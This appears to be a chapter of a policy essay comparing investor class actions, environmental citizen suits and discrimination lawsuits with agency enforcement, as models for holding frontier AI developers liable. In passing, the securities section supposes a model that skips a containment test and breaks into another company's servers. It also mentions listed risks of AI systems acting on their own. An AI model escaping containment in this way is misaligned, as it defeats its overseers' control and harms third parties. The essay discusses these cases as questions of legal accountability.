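Private suits have returned far more money to investors than the SEC has. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* puts class action settlements at $3.7 billion in 2024, against $345 million recovered through the SEC. Labaton is a law firm that brings such suits, but its presentation of the figures can't explain so large a gap.

The people who misled investors rarely pay toward the settlements. Of 878 settlements in Correia and Klausner's data, individual defendants contributed to only 43, or about 5 percent. The company and its insurer paid the rest. The SEC imposed monetary penalties on individuals in 205 of 297 cases and permanently barred people from running public companies in 101. Correia and Klausner also matched class actions to SEC cases about the same conduct. The SEC had punished at least one individual in 196 of these pairs, but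 an individual paid toward the private settlement in only 24 of them.

Everyone negotiating has a reason to prefer this outcome. The chief executive, who is usually a defendant, has a large say in whether the company settles. Insurance covers a settlement but not serious misconduct proved at trial, so executives have much more to fear from a verdict. The investors' lawyer earns the same percentage whoever pays.

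Critics say such a settlement just moves money among shareholders. Suppose false accounts push a share's price to $50 when it is worth $40, and a pension fund buys 1,000 shares. When the truth comes out, the fund loses $10,000. If it recovers that sum from the company, the cost falls on the company's current shareholders, who may include the fund itself, while whoever sold at $50 keeps the extra $10,000. A fund with a broad portfolio will sell at inflated prices in some frauds and buy at them in others. Its gains and losses roughly cancel out over the years even if nobody sues, and fees take a quarter or more of each settlement.

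The objection is strong against securities suits as a way to compensate investors, but the suits can still be worth having as a deterrent if they penalize the guilty executives. Correia and Klausner find that chief executives, finance chiefs and other officers were more likely to lose their jobs after a class action, and that those who left were less likely to find a comparable post at another public company. Executives lost their jobs more often after SEC cases, but the effect of private suits was still substantial. Correia and Klausner compared these executives with others whose companies had corrected their accounts but faced no lawsuit, to separate the effect of a suit from the disgrace of having published false accounts.

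There is also some evidence that the threat deters other companies. *The Deterrent Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation* (Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that after a company got into trouble, others in its industry reported less aggressive accounts, and that both SEC enforcement and class actions appeared to contribute. Deterring other companies is the last step in the chain from an injury to prevention, and the hardest to observe. It is easier to observe in accounting because every public company has to publish its results in a standard form. AI developers don't publish anything comparable about how carefully they contain their models.

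### A private case that needed the SEC

The case of the sportswear company Under Armour shows that a private suit can recover far more than an agency's penalty while relying on the agency's work. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* recounts that the SEC fined the company $9 million for misleading investors about its sales growth. The agency alleged disclosure failures but no fraud or intent. A court had already dismissed a suit by investors, but news of the SEC's investigation let them revive it, and they used the agency's findings to meet the stricter pleading rules. The company eventually settled for $434 million, about 48 times the SEC's penalty.

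The $434 million Under Armour paid to investors would do much more to deter a company from misleading investors than the $9 million it paid to the SEC. But without the SEC, Under Armour might well have paid neither, because the investors couldn't demand documents until they had a convincing complaint, and a public investigation helped them write one.

Most successful suits don't follow this pattern. The SEC brought only 391 cases of the relevant kind in the years that Correia and Klausner studied, so more than half of the 878 settlements probably came without an SEC case. Investors need the SEC's help when a company admits nothing, but they can often manage alone when it has corrected its own accounts, which amounts to admitting that the accounts were wrong.

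The Regulatory Review also describes a working paper in which Khurana, Kyung and Li study this dependence more systematically. As a natural experiment, they used policies that gave the SEC better access to audit records, witness testimony and other information. If private suits were a substitute for the agency, they should have become less common as the SEC grew stronger. Instead, class action filings rose, which suggests that the two are complements. If the effect also runs in reverse, a weaker SEC should lead to fewer private suits, or at least weaker ones.

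### What happened when the SEC pulled back

The last two years offer a rough test. The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, of the law firm Sidley Austin, call this the lowest number in at least 20 years. The number fell again the next year, to 348 (SEC 2026).

Enforcement against public companies, the usual targets of class actions, fell much further. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC began 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56. The previous low since 2010 was 37. Settlements in these cases totaled $184 million, more than $600 million less than the year before.

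The SEC's current leaders call this a change of focus. In the agency's fiscal 2025 release, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they say their predecessors rushed out many cases before the January 2025 inauguration. They also point to 95 actions since fiscal 2022 over bookkeeping violations, and say fraud cases can take two years or more to show results. They are partly right, since a count gives the same weight to a missing record and a billion-dollar fraud, and the SEC returned about $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times as much as in the previous year. But more patience with fraud cases doesn't obviously explain a 71 percent drop in actions against public companies.

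Like the SEC's cases, private suits fell at first. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counts 226 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. Investors then filed 121 in the first half of 2026, up 30 percent from the previous six months. The consultancy NERA, which counts separately, found 118 federal filings in the same half-year. At that pace, the 2026 total would beat the record of 233 set in 2023, according to Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026).

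The details only weakly support the idea that private lawyers took over as the SEC pulled back. Filings rose only about 6 percent over a full year, from 114 in the first half of 2025. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, filings against technology companies rose from 9 to 24, which accounts for more than half of the total increase between those two periods. The typical share price drop behind a suit also reached 23 percent, the highest in 14 years. Lawyers sue after large price drops, and AI and technology shares had many of them, so filings might have risen just as much under a busy SEC.

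Filing counts would also miss the kind of damage the Under Armour case suggests. A lawyer can file a complaint without help from the SEC, but the lack of an investigation matters later, when a judge asks for specific facts. The damage would therefore show up as more dismissals and smaller settlements, and most of the suits from 2026 haven't reached that stage.

### Keeping investors out of court

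The SEC is bringing fewer cases itself and has also made it easier for companies to avoid private ones. On September 17, 2025, it dropped its longstanding opposition to companies going public with a clause that sends investors' claims to private arbitration. Supporters argue that companies now settle weak claims because they fear juries, and that arbitration would let them contest those claims on the merits. Natalia Renta, who opposes the change, notes in Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* that only one of the more than 330 companies that went public in the year after the change used such a clause.

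Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business is among the frontier developers, has bylaws that first send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Federal law lets only federal courts hear the most important securities fraud claims, so the Texas court has to turn those away. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that the bylaws then send those claims to arbitration.

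The ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration requirement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) finds that the ban appears to apply in every forum, so a shareholder who escaped arbitration would still have to sue alone. Most shareholders will have lost too little to make that worthwhile. The bylaws also apply the 1995 Act's pleading rules in state court and arbitration, an approach that Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* describes as novel and legally untested.

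Other companies may be waiting to see whether judges uphold all this. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large ones are, can do the same. If the practice spreads, investors will lose much of their power to sue while the SEC is also suing less. Private lawsuits can't be relied on to make up for a weak agency if the agency can help companies opt out of them.

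### Investor suits against AI companies

Investors have so far sued AI companies mainly over money. Many of the suits concern "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do or how much it uses AI, and the share price falls when the truth comes out. Insurance Journal (2025) attributed a rise in AI-related filings in early 2025 to such accusations. Cornerstone Research counts 7 AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 suits, seven concerned AI development and five data centers.

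These suits involve huge sums. They made up 13 percent of the main category of filings in early 2026, but 73 percent of the market value that the companies being sued had lost since their peaks. Just two of them accounted for $1.2 trillion. (These are falls in share value, and any damages would be far smaller.)

Investors could in principle bring the same kind of suit over safety. Several frontier developers now have public shareholders, including Anthropic, which held a record-breaking stock offering in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Suppose a listed developer states in its annual report that every model passes a containment test before release, but its managers know that the latest model skipped the test. The model then breaks into another company's servers, the skipped test comes to light, and the shares drop 20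 percent. People who bought shares after the report came out would have a good claim.

Real safety statements are rarely so definite. Courts treat a promise to "take safety seriously" as too vague for any investor to rely on. The 1995 Act also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, and that protection could cover a company's description of its plans for future models.

Developers have given investors many warnings. Anthropic's registration statement, which it filed before selling shares, has more than 90 pages of them and mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the listed risks include AI systems acting on their own. A shareholder who read this could hardly claim to be surprised if a model did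 so. But a warning that something might happen can still be misleading if it has already happened. A federal appeals court took that view in 2021 in a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had repeated general warnings about security problems without revealing one it had already found.

The rules are much tougher on statements a company makes when selling new shares. Correia and Klausner note that if a registration statement contains a material falsehood, the company is liable even if it was careful and honest. This resembles the strict liability that Gabriel Weil wants for AI accidents, but it covers only what the company told investors. A developer that had accurately described the risk of a disaster could cause one and owe its shareholders nothing.

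The safety plans that three states require contain more specific commitments than advertisements do, so they could support suits by shareholders as well as by injured people. Investors would then be relying on public rules, much as they rely on the SEC's requirement that companies publish accounts. They would also still need evidence, before discovery begins, of what happened inside the company.

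Even a successful investor suit protects only the value of the shares, so harm to anyone else counts only if it lowers the share price, and it may barely do so. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model that does $10 billion of harm to strangers, and the market expects courts to make it pay for a tenth of that. The expected bill is $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. A drop that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes, and investors would have no loss worth suing over. If customers also left in disgust and the shares fell by a fifth, investors could claim for a $200 billion drop, although the harm to strangers would be the same. Investor suits are therefore weakest where injury suits and regulators are also weak, because a company that expects no consequences for hurting people has little bad news to hide from its shareholders.

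The same suits could even penalize caution. Suppose a developer tells investors that its next model is on schedule while holding it back because it failed a containment test. When the delay comes out and the shares fall, the investors have a plausible fraud claim. The company could have avoided the claim by being honest about the delay. But the damages would depend on how much shareholders lost because of the delay, and would not be reduced because it kept people safe.

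## The environmental record: citizen suits as a backstop

In a citizen suit, a private person or group enforces the law as an agency would, whereas investors sue to recover their own money and any benefit to the public is a side effect. Congress expected agencies to fall short when it wrote the main federal pollution laws in the 1970s, so it let ordinary people sue polluters for violations. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in 1970 that no enforcement agency, however well staffed, could watch for every violation. There are now more than fifty years of evidence on how well this works.

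### How a citizen suit works

Suppose a factory's permit lets it release 10 kilograms of ammonia a day into a river, and it has been releasing 15. Before suing, a local river group must notify the factory, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and then usually wait 60 days. This gives the factory time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. If the government is already prosecuting the factory diligently, the group can't sue. Otherwise the group can ask a federal judge to order the factory to comply and to impose a civil penalty, which goes to the US Treasury. The group also needs standing, and many of the leading cases on standing began as environmental suits.

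Citizen suits produce no damages for a lawyer to share, so the pollution laws let the judge make a losing polluter pay the group's legal fees. Critics have accused environmental groups of filing easy cases to collect these fees. In *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) studied federal environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016 and found that environmental groups received fees in only 17 percent of their cases. The records cover mostly suits against the federal government. Fees may be more common in suits against polluters, because most of those settle and a settlement can include legal fees.

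People also use the term "citizen suit" for cases against the government itself. Anyone with standing can sue an agency that misses a deadline set by Congress, or challenge a rule or permit as unlawful. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun describe 141 suits between 2005 and 2015 over missed deadlines for protecting endangered species. The plaintiffs prevailed in about three-quarters of them, and the government completed 1,766 overdue decisions as a result. But these suits require an agency with duties set by statute. Congress has given no agency such duties for frontier AI, so plaintiffs would have no missed deadline to sue over.

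Suits against polluters are therefore the closer parallel for AI. They made up only 18 percent of the citizen suits in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's study, though that broad total includes companies' challenges to federal rules.

### Proof from the polluter's own reports

The Clean Water Act makes it unusually easy to sue a polluter. A plant that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which typically sets numerical limits on particular pollutants. The plant must measure what it releases and file the results in public reports. In the ammonia example, the river group only has to compare the limit in the factory's permit with the discharge the factory reported, both of which are public.

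The river group therefore avoids most of the steps at which the dentist's case against an AI company could fail. It doesn't need discovery to learn what the factory released, and it doesn't have to prove that the factory was careless or that the ammonia killed any particular fish.

The Clean Air Act also lets citizens sue polluters, but its permits combine many overlapping requirements, and outsiders struggle to verify a violation. In a search of court filings, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found 784 citizen suits under the Clean Water Act and 148 under the Clean Air Act. Because the right to sue is similar under both laws, much of this difference probably arises because Clean Water Act violations are easier to prove.

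### How many suits citizens file

Citizens rarely sue, even under the Clean Water Act. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun compare 170 citizen suits against private entities with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions over the same 16 years. The 170 is probably too low, because it matches the number of discharge-permit cases in a sample of 400 suits, whereas their full search found 784, or about 7.5 percent of the government's total. Mark Ryan separately counted 567 suits against defendants other than the federal government between 2007 and 2016.

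But 784 suits is about 49 a year for the whole country, which has roughly 19,000 major permitted dischargers. Under the three main pollution laws, citizens filed about 80 suits a year against polluters, while federal enforcers issued about 2,500 orders. Much of the gap is due to funding. The EPA spent at least $540 million a year on enforcement between 2011 and 2016, while the Sierra Club, one of the most active environmental plaintiffs, spent around $60 million a year on all its programs.

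Christopher Rea's research group found a long decline in environmental litigation of every kind. His article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits," counts 415 federal environmental suits in 2022, including those the government brought, or about one in every 640 federal civil cases. The table compares the three main types of plaintiff.

| Plaintiff | Usual defendants | Share of cases won |
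|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Companies | About 70% |
| Environmental groups | The federal government, then companies | About half |
| Companies | Other companies, then the federal government | Just over a third, leaving out suits against other companies |

The government's higher success rate doesn't prove that it chooses better cases, because environmental groups mostly sue the government, and judges often defer to an agency's technical decisions. The groups succeed in half of their suits, which suggests that few are frivolous.

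### Where citizens file them

If citizen suits were a good backstop, people would file more of them in states where the government enforces the law less. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun tested this for the pollution laws and, after adjusting for the number of permits in each state, found no relationship between how actively governments enforced the law and how many suits people filed.

The number of environmental groups in a state was a much better predictor. States in the top 15 percent by this measure could expect 49 cases over the 16 years, compared with 11 in the median state. Plaintiffs also favored the Ninth Circuit, a group of western states whose federal courts have a reputation for sympathy to environmental claims. Washington State had 148 cases under the pollution laws, counting those against the government, while Texas, with about five times as many permitted facilities, had no more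 than 24.

In *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, Adelman and Glicksman (2020) found the same pattern in suits under two other laws, one that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions and one that protects endangered species. More than 100,000 federal actions a year could be challenged, but suits led to only about 130 district court orders. People filed suits overwhelmingly where concern for the environment was already high. Adelman and Glicksman conclude that there is little evidence that the suits serve as a backstop, although they credit them with restraining presidents whose aims conflicted with the statutes. Their study covers suits against the government, so it is weaker evidence on whether citizens can police companies.

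Rea finds that environmental groups concentrate on land use and conservation in the West, and seldom sue east of the Rocky Mountains. Federal lawyers concentrate on waste and pollution in more populated, industrial places such as New Jersey and Ohio. If the federal government stopped suing, the groups would have to change where they sue and what they sue about to replace it.

### What a single case can change

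These counts may understate what citizen suits achieve. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun distinguish "wholesale" litigation, which challenges broad rules, from "retail" litigation, which concerns a single decision or facility. They think suits against individual polluters have only a modest effect. Reddy (2022), in *No Accounting for Accountability*, objects that a suit against one plant can change the rules for many others.

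Reddy's example is a case against Formosa Plastics in Texas. The company's permit prohibited floating solids "in other than trace amounts", a much vaguer standard than a numerical limit. A local group brought to court hundreds of bags of plastic waste collected downstream. In 2019 the judge decided that a trace meant a barely visible amount and that Formosa had released more. The company then agreed to cleanup measures and penalties costing about $50 million. Texas regulators adopted a stricter reading, allowing no plastic at all, and planned to write it into the permits of more than 150 other dischargers.

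Other citizen suits have had large effects. Morath, in *Trump administration moves to block public from enforcing environmental protection laws*, cites cases that halted construction of a dam to protect an endangered species and ended the injection of wastewater into groundwater. Another suit won $14.2 million in penalties over illegal emissions from a petrochemical plant, but it took 16 years.

Reddy is right that counting cases misses this influence. The Formosa case even happened in Texas, where such suits are rare. But the group's suit depended on a permit that a state agency had written, and the ruling spread to other plants because the same agency decided to change their permits.

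### When the government does less

The early 1980s provide the best evidence that citizens take on more enforcement when the government cuts back. The EPA referred 184 cases to the Justice Department for enforcement in 1979 but only 47 in 1982, under President Reagan. The number of notices from citizens planning to sue rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984. A study for the EPA at the time linked the growth in citizen suits to the decline in the agency's enforcement.

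But citizens responded late. The EPA's referrals had already recovered to 199 in 1983, a year before the notices reached 178. A notice is also only a threat to sue, and between 1995 and 2002, people sent about 650 notices a year and filed about 70 suits.

Citizen suits can also change what the government does. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to measure this effect. A plain comparison would mislead because bad polluters attract both citizen suits and regulators, so they used differences in the courts that should affect regulators' behavior only by changing whether citizens sue. They found that citizen suits led to more public monitoring but significantly fewer public sanctions. Regulators seem to leave the punishment to the citizens who sue.

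This means that some citizen suits impose penalties an agency would otherwise have imposed itself, so counting the suits overstates how much enforcement they add. The problem should shrink when an agency has nearly stopped punishing anyone, because the suits would displace little. But an agency without inspectors can't increase its monitoring either. The study also covered only Clean Water Act cases against publicly owned sewage plants.

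### The federal retreat since 2025

Federal enforcement has fallen again in President Trump's second term. News Made Clear's *US environmental lawsuits fell sharply under Trump as coal inquiry faces scrutiny* (2026) cites a review that found far fewer new civil suits on referral from the EPA in the term's first year. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency's broad retreat from protecting air and water. The Justice Department has also sued states that are trying to hold oil companies accountable, according to *DOJ's Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say* (Drugmand, 2026).

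Nobody seems to have published a count of citizen suits for 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether private groups have filled any of the gap. Earlier figures suggest they would struggle, because citizens would have to file about four times as many suits as before to replace even a tenth of the 2,500 orders that federal enforcers used to issue each year.

### The government defends xAI

The administration is also trying to restrict citizen suits, and its test case involves the frontier developer xAI. On February 13, 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI over a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies the company's Colossus 2 data center. It sued 60 days later. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), the suit alleges that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech run the plant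 without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires.

The plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. Mississippi regulators had told xAI that turbines running for less than a year need no permit. If the NAACP is right about the law, this is the kind of case Congress created citizen suits for, because neither the state nor the EPA was going to act.

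In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and then dismiss the suit. Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* notes that the federal government had never intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for dismissal. The department mainly argues that because the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, private groups can't enforce a law when the executive decides not to. It also cites national security, because it uses a version of xAI's Grok model that depends on the data center. E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* reports that xAI goes further and calls the Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision itself unconstitutional.

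A serious argument for the government's side is that voters can punish a president for enforcing the law badly but have no such power over the NAACP. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the relief the plaintiffs want could cut off power to the data center, and elected officials might reasonably want a say in that. But Congress was elected too, and it gave citizens the right to sue because it didn't trust the executive to enforce these laws alone.

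On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation of the Clean Air Act" that would give it that power. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the government responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit. The judge has also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit (Law360, *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). Neither ruling settles whether the plant broke the law.

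If higher courts accept the government's theory, citizen suits will fail whenever the executive opposes them, which is when a backstop matters most. King (2026), in *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*, expects the theory to extend to antitrust and civil rights laws with similar provisions, and suggests that some Supreme Court justices might be receptive. The theory would also threaten any citizen suit provision in a future federal AI law, and the government could make the same national security argument for any developer whose models it uses. Injury suits under state law would be safer, because a plaintiff who seeks compensation for a personal loss isn't enforcing a federal statute on the public's behalf.

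### A discharge report for AI

The NAACP can sue over the turbines' exhaust because a federal law regulates it and lets citizens enforce the rules. No comparable law covers the models that the turbines power. For citizens to be able to sue a frontier developer in the same way, legislators would have to set a definite standard, require public evidence of whether the developer meets it, and give outsiders a right to sue.

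California, New York and Illinois require safety plans and incident reports, which supply part of this. But each developer writes its own plan, unlike a factory, which doesn't write its own permit. The laws also leave enforcement to the attorney general.

Procedural duties would be the easiest for citizens to enforce. Anyone can check whether a developer published its plan, and if the law made the records public, anyone could also check whether it reported an incident within 72 hours or completed its yearly audit. Procedural claims account for almost 40 percent of environmental citizen suits. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun suspect that this is partly because many groups can't afford scientific experts. But a developer could complete all the paperwork on time and still release a dangerous model.

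Numerical limits would be closer to a discharge permit. A law might require every frontier model to take a standard containment test, allow at most one escape in 10,000 attempts, and make the developer publish the result. A citizen could then prove a violation by comparing two numbers, as the river group did. But someone would have to design the test, choose the limit and revise both as models improve. Chemists agree on how to measure ammonia, but developers have no containment test that is nearly as reliable, and a model that passes a test may behave differently in use.

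Someone would also have to check that developers report honestly. Knowingly falsifying a discharge report is a crime, but a river group can't inspect the factory's equipment or prosecute its managers. Citizens can rely on the reports partly because public officials can do both. People outside an AI company could test its released models themselves, much as the Texas plaintiffs collected plastic downstream, but not models the company uses only internally.

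In other ways, citizen suits might work better for AI than for pollution. Eighty suits a year reach few of the thousands of polluters, but the same number would be a heavy burden on a handful of frontier developers. Location would also matter less, because an order against a developer in California could change a model that people use in every state, while an order against a factory in Washington State does nothing for a river in Texas.

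A state that already requires safety plans could, without creating a new agency, let citizens sue over broken commitments and recover their legal fees. That would help if an attorney general were unwilling to act. But developers write the plans themselves, so those who expected such suits would have a reason to promise less.

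## The civil rights record: discrimination suits with and without an agency

Employment discrimination law depends on private suits even more than securities or pollution law does. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) takes complaints under it but can't fine a private employer or order it to hire anyone. If the two sides don't settle, either the EEOC or the person who complained has to go to court. In fiscal 2024 the EEOC received 88,531 complaints and filed 111 lawsuits.

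### Why Congress chose lawsuits

Farhang (2009), in *The Political Development of Job Discrimination Litigation, 1963–1976*, recounts that the law's strongest supporters, liberal civil rights advocates, asked for an agency modeled on the National Labor Relations Board, which hears complaints and issues orders. They wanted no private lawsuits. But Democrats were divided and opponents could filibuster the bill in the Senate, so its fate depended on conservative Republicans, who defeated the strong agency and put private suits in its place. At first, the EEOC could only investigate and try to bring the two sides to an agreement. In 1972, Congress let it file its own suits.

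Farhang's later book, *The Litigation State* (2010), argues that Congress turns to private suits when it distrusts the president who would run the agency. Private suits, though the weaker option, have an advantage here because a president can tell an agency to stop suing but can't give that order to thousands of workers and their lawyers. Congress does, however, have to make suing worthwhile for them.

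Farhang (2007), in *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants*, shows how much control legislators have over whether people sue. A worker who thinks only of money will sue if the expected award times the chance of winning exceeds the expected cost. Suppose discrimination cost a worker $1,000, the chance of winning is 50 percent and the suit would cost $1,000. The worker can expect to lose $500 by suing. If Congress triples the damages, the worker can expect to gain $500 by suing over the same injury. If it also eases the burden of proof and the chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the expected gain is $1,400. If losing employers must also pay the winner's costs, the expected gain is $2,200.

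Congress used all three methods in 1991. Since 1989, the Supreme Court had issued seven decisions that made discrimination cases harder to win or more expensive to bring, and a Democratic Congress overrode most of them. Until then, a successful Title VII plaintiff could recover little except back pay and legal fees, so a woman whose boss harassed her but didn't dismiss her had no money to claim. The 1991 Act also added punitive damages, compensation for distress and other losses, and the right to a jury. Farhang found that more people filed claims as a result.

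Not every incentive to sue has worked as well. Eisenberg and Schwab, whose study Farhang reviews, looked at a 1976 law that made losing defendants pay the legal fees of civil rights plaintiffs. They found little evidence that the law led to more suits against state officers who had violated people's constitutional rights. They suspected that victims know more about the damages they might win than about who pays the lawyers.

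### What the EEOC adds to a private suit

A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. The agency investigates at no cost to the worker and tries to settle the dispute. After that, the worker may sue regardless of what the agency concluded. The investigation lets the worker see the employer's explanation before committing to an expensive case, and a favorable finding makes it easier to attract a lawyer.

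Comparing Title VII with an 1866 law gives a rough idea of how much this help is worth. The 1866 law let victims of racial discrimination sue for punitive damages before a jury, with no agency involved. Title VII offered neither punitive damages nor jury trials before 1991. Farhang's formula predicts that people with race claims would prefer the older law, yet far more of them sued under Title VII. Farhang thinks the EEOC's role very likely helps to explain this. Title VII also covers some conduct that the 1866 law doesn't, which may be part of the reason. Still, this looks like another case of private suits working better beside an agency, as investors' suits did beside the SEC.

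### Government reviews compared with lawsuits

Companies with federal contracts used to face a second enforcer. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, part of the Labor Department, could review a contractor's hiring and promotion practices and ask for changes. It couldn't sue, but it could seek back pay for workers and bar a company from federal contracts. These compliance reviews resemble what an inspector of AI developers might do, and they make it possible to compare agency oversight with lawsuits in the same workplaces.

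Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, made that comparison for 814 workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year. Kalev and Dobbin matched those reports with a survey that asked when each workplace had first faced a review or a Title VII lawsuit, and how many of each had followed. They measured how the makeup of each workplace's management changed after a review or lawsuit, allowing for nationwide yearly changes and the employer's other personnel policies. About two-thirds of the workplaces had been sued and a third had been reviewed.

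The timing matters because the reviews changed under President Reagan. The office carried out more reviews with half the staff, and the reviews became quicker and less intrusive. The number of people who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986.

The table applies Kalev and Dobbin's estimates to an employer with the typical number of reviews (two) or lawsuits (six). It gives the rise in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. If 15 percent of a workplace's managers were white women, a 34 percent rise in the odds would bring their share to about 19 percent.

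| | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews, the first in the 1970s | 34% | 25% | 37% |
| Two reviews, the first between 1981 and 1992 | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Six lawsuits, the first in the 1970s | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| Six lawsuits, the first between 1981 and 1992 | 20% | 10% | 7% |

While the government was serious about enforcement, its reviews achieved roughly two to four times as much as lawsuits, with fewer interventions. Once it lost interest, lawsuits did better than reviews for women, though not for Black men. Several of the smaller estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the exact ranking in the lower rows is uncertain, but the sharp drop in the value of a first review is much clearer.

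The early reviews also had lasting effects. Workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s still had more women and Black men in management in the 1990s than they would have had without the reviews. Kalev and Dobbin think this is because reviewers made employers change their routines for recruiting and promoting people, whereas the incentive created by a lawsuit weakens with time. They cite research by Wooten and James, which found that managers at repeatedly sued companies tended to defend their practices, treat each case as an isolated problem and concentrate on beating the lawsuit.

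These results are limited as a guide to deterrence. More diverse management isn't the same as less discrimination, and Title VII doesn't require it. The EEOC brought some of the lawsuits in the survey. The reviews and lawsuits also weren't randomly assigned, although Kalev and Dobbin checked that management had not already begun to change in the years before a first suit.

The civil rights record does support the argument for giving people a right to sue as insurance against a future president. Reagan's appointees weakened the reviews of federal contractors within a few years, but couldn't weaken lawsuits in the same way. In January 2025, President Trump went further and revoked the 1965 executive order that authorized the reviews for race and sex. He couldn't revoke the right to sue under Title VII, because Title VII is a statute.

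### How individual claims end

Most people who use that right get little from it. Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster's *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010) follows a random sample of more than 1,600 federal employment discrimination cases filed between 1988 and 2003. More than 90 percent had a single plaintiff. Judges dismissed 19 percent of the cases and ruled for the employer without a trial in another 18 percent. About 58 percent settled, typically for around $30,000. Only 6 percent reached trial, and employees won a third of those.

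For a large company, $30,000 is less than the cost of defending the case. The sum would do more to deter discrimination if every victim claimed it, but very few do. Kalev and Dobbin cite an estimate by Nielsen and Nelson that 0.85 percent of African Americans who felt they had suffered discrimination filed a complaint with the EEOC. In a later review of the research, Dobbin and Kalev conclude that the legal system rarely protects plaintiffs from retaliation or corrects what the employer did.

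Most people who complain have lost a job rather than failed to get one. John Donohue and Peter Siegelman reported in 1991 that complaints to the EEOC about hiring outnumbered those about firing by 50 percent in 1966. By 1985, there were more than six complaints about firing for every one about hiring.

This was partly because early suits had ended the most blatant practices, such as refusing to consider Black applicants at all. But the change also alters employers' incentives, because rejecting a Black applicant carries almost no risk of a suit, while hiring the same person and later dismissing them carries a real risk. Donohue and Siegelman suggested that discrimination law might therefore discourage some employers from hiring the people it protects.

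Kalev and Dobbin found that workplaces first sued in the 1980s had lower odds of employing Black managers in the 1990s, by about 7 percent for women and 11 percent for men, before counting the positive effect of repeated suits. They also describe a study by Skaggs, which found that lawsuits moved more women into supermarket management in parts of the country with progressive federal courts. Competing supermarkets that had not been sued also promoted more women, a wider deterrent effect that is usually hard to observe. But after a settlement or award, the share of women managers fell again at both the sued supermarkets and their competitors.

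Rejected applicants rarely sue, mainly because they know too little about the hiring decision. A dismissed employee knows the supervisor, remembers what was said and can often see who took over the job. A rejected applicant gets a form email and doesn't know who else applied, who was hired or how the employer chose. Discrimination in hiring usually shows only when someone compares hundreds of applicants, and each applicant sees only their own result.

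An agency can make that comparison because it already holds employers' yearly reports, and a member of the EEOC can open an investigation even if nobody has complained. Private lawyers can get the same kind of records only after they have found a client and survived a motion to dismiss.

### When courts find no right to sue

Title VII states plainly that individuals may sue. Other civil rights laws leave unclear whether they may, so judges can end private enforcement of those laws in a single decision.

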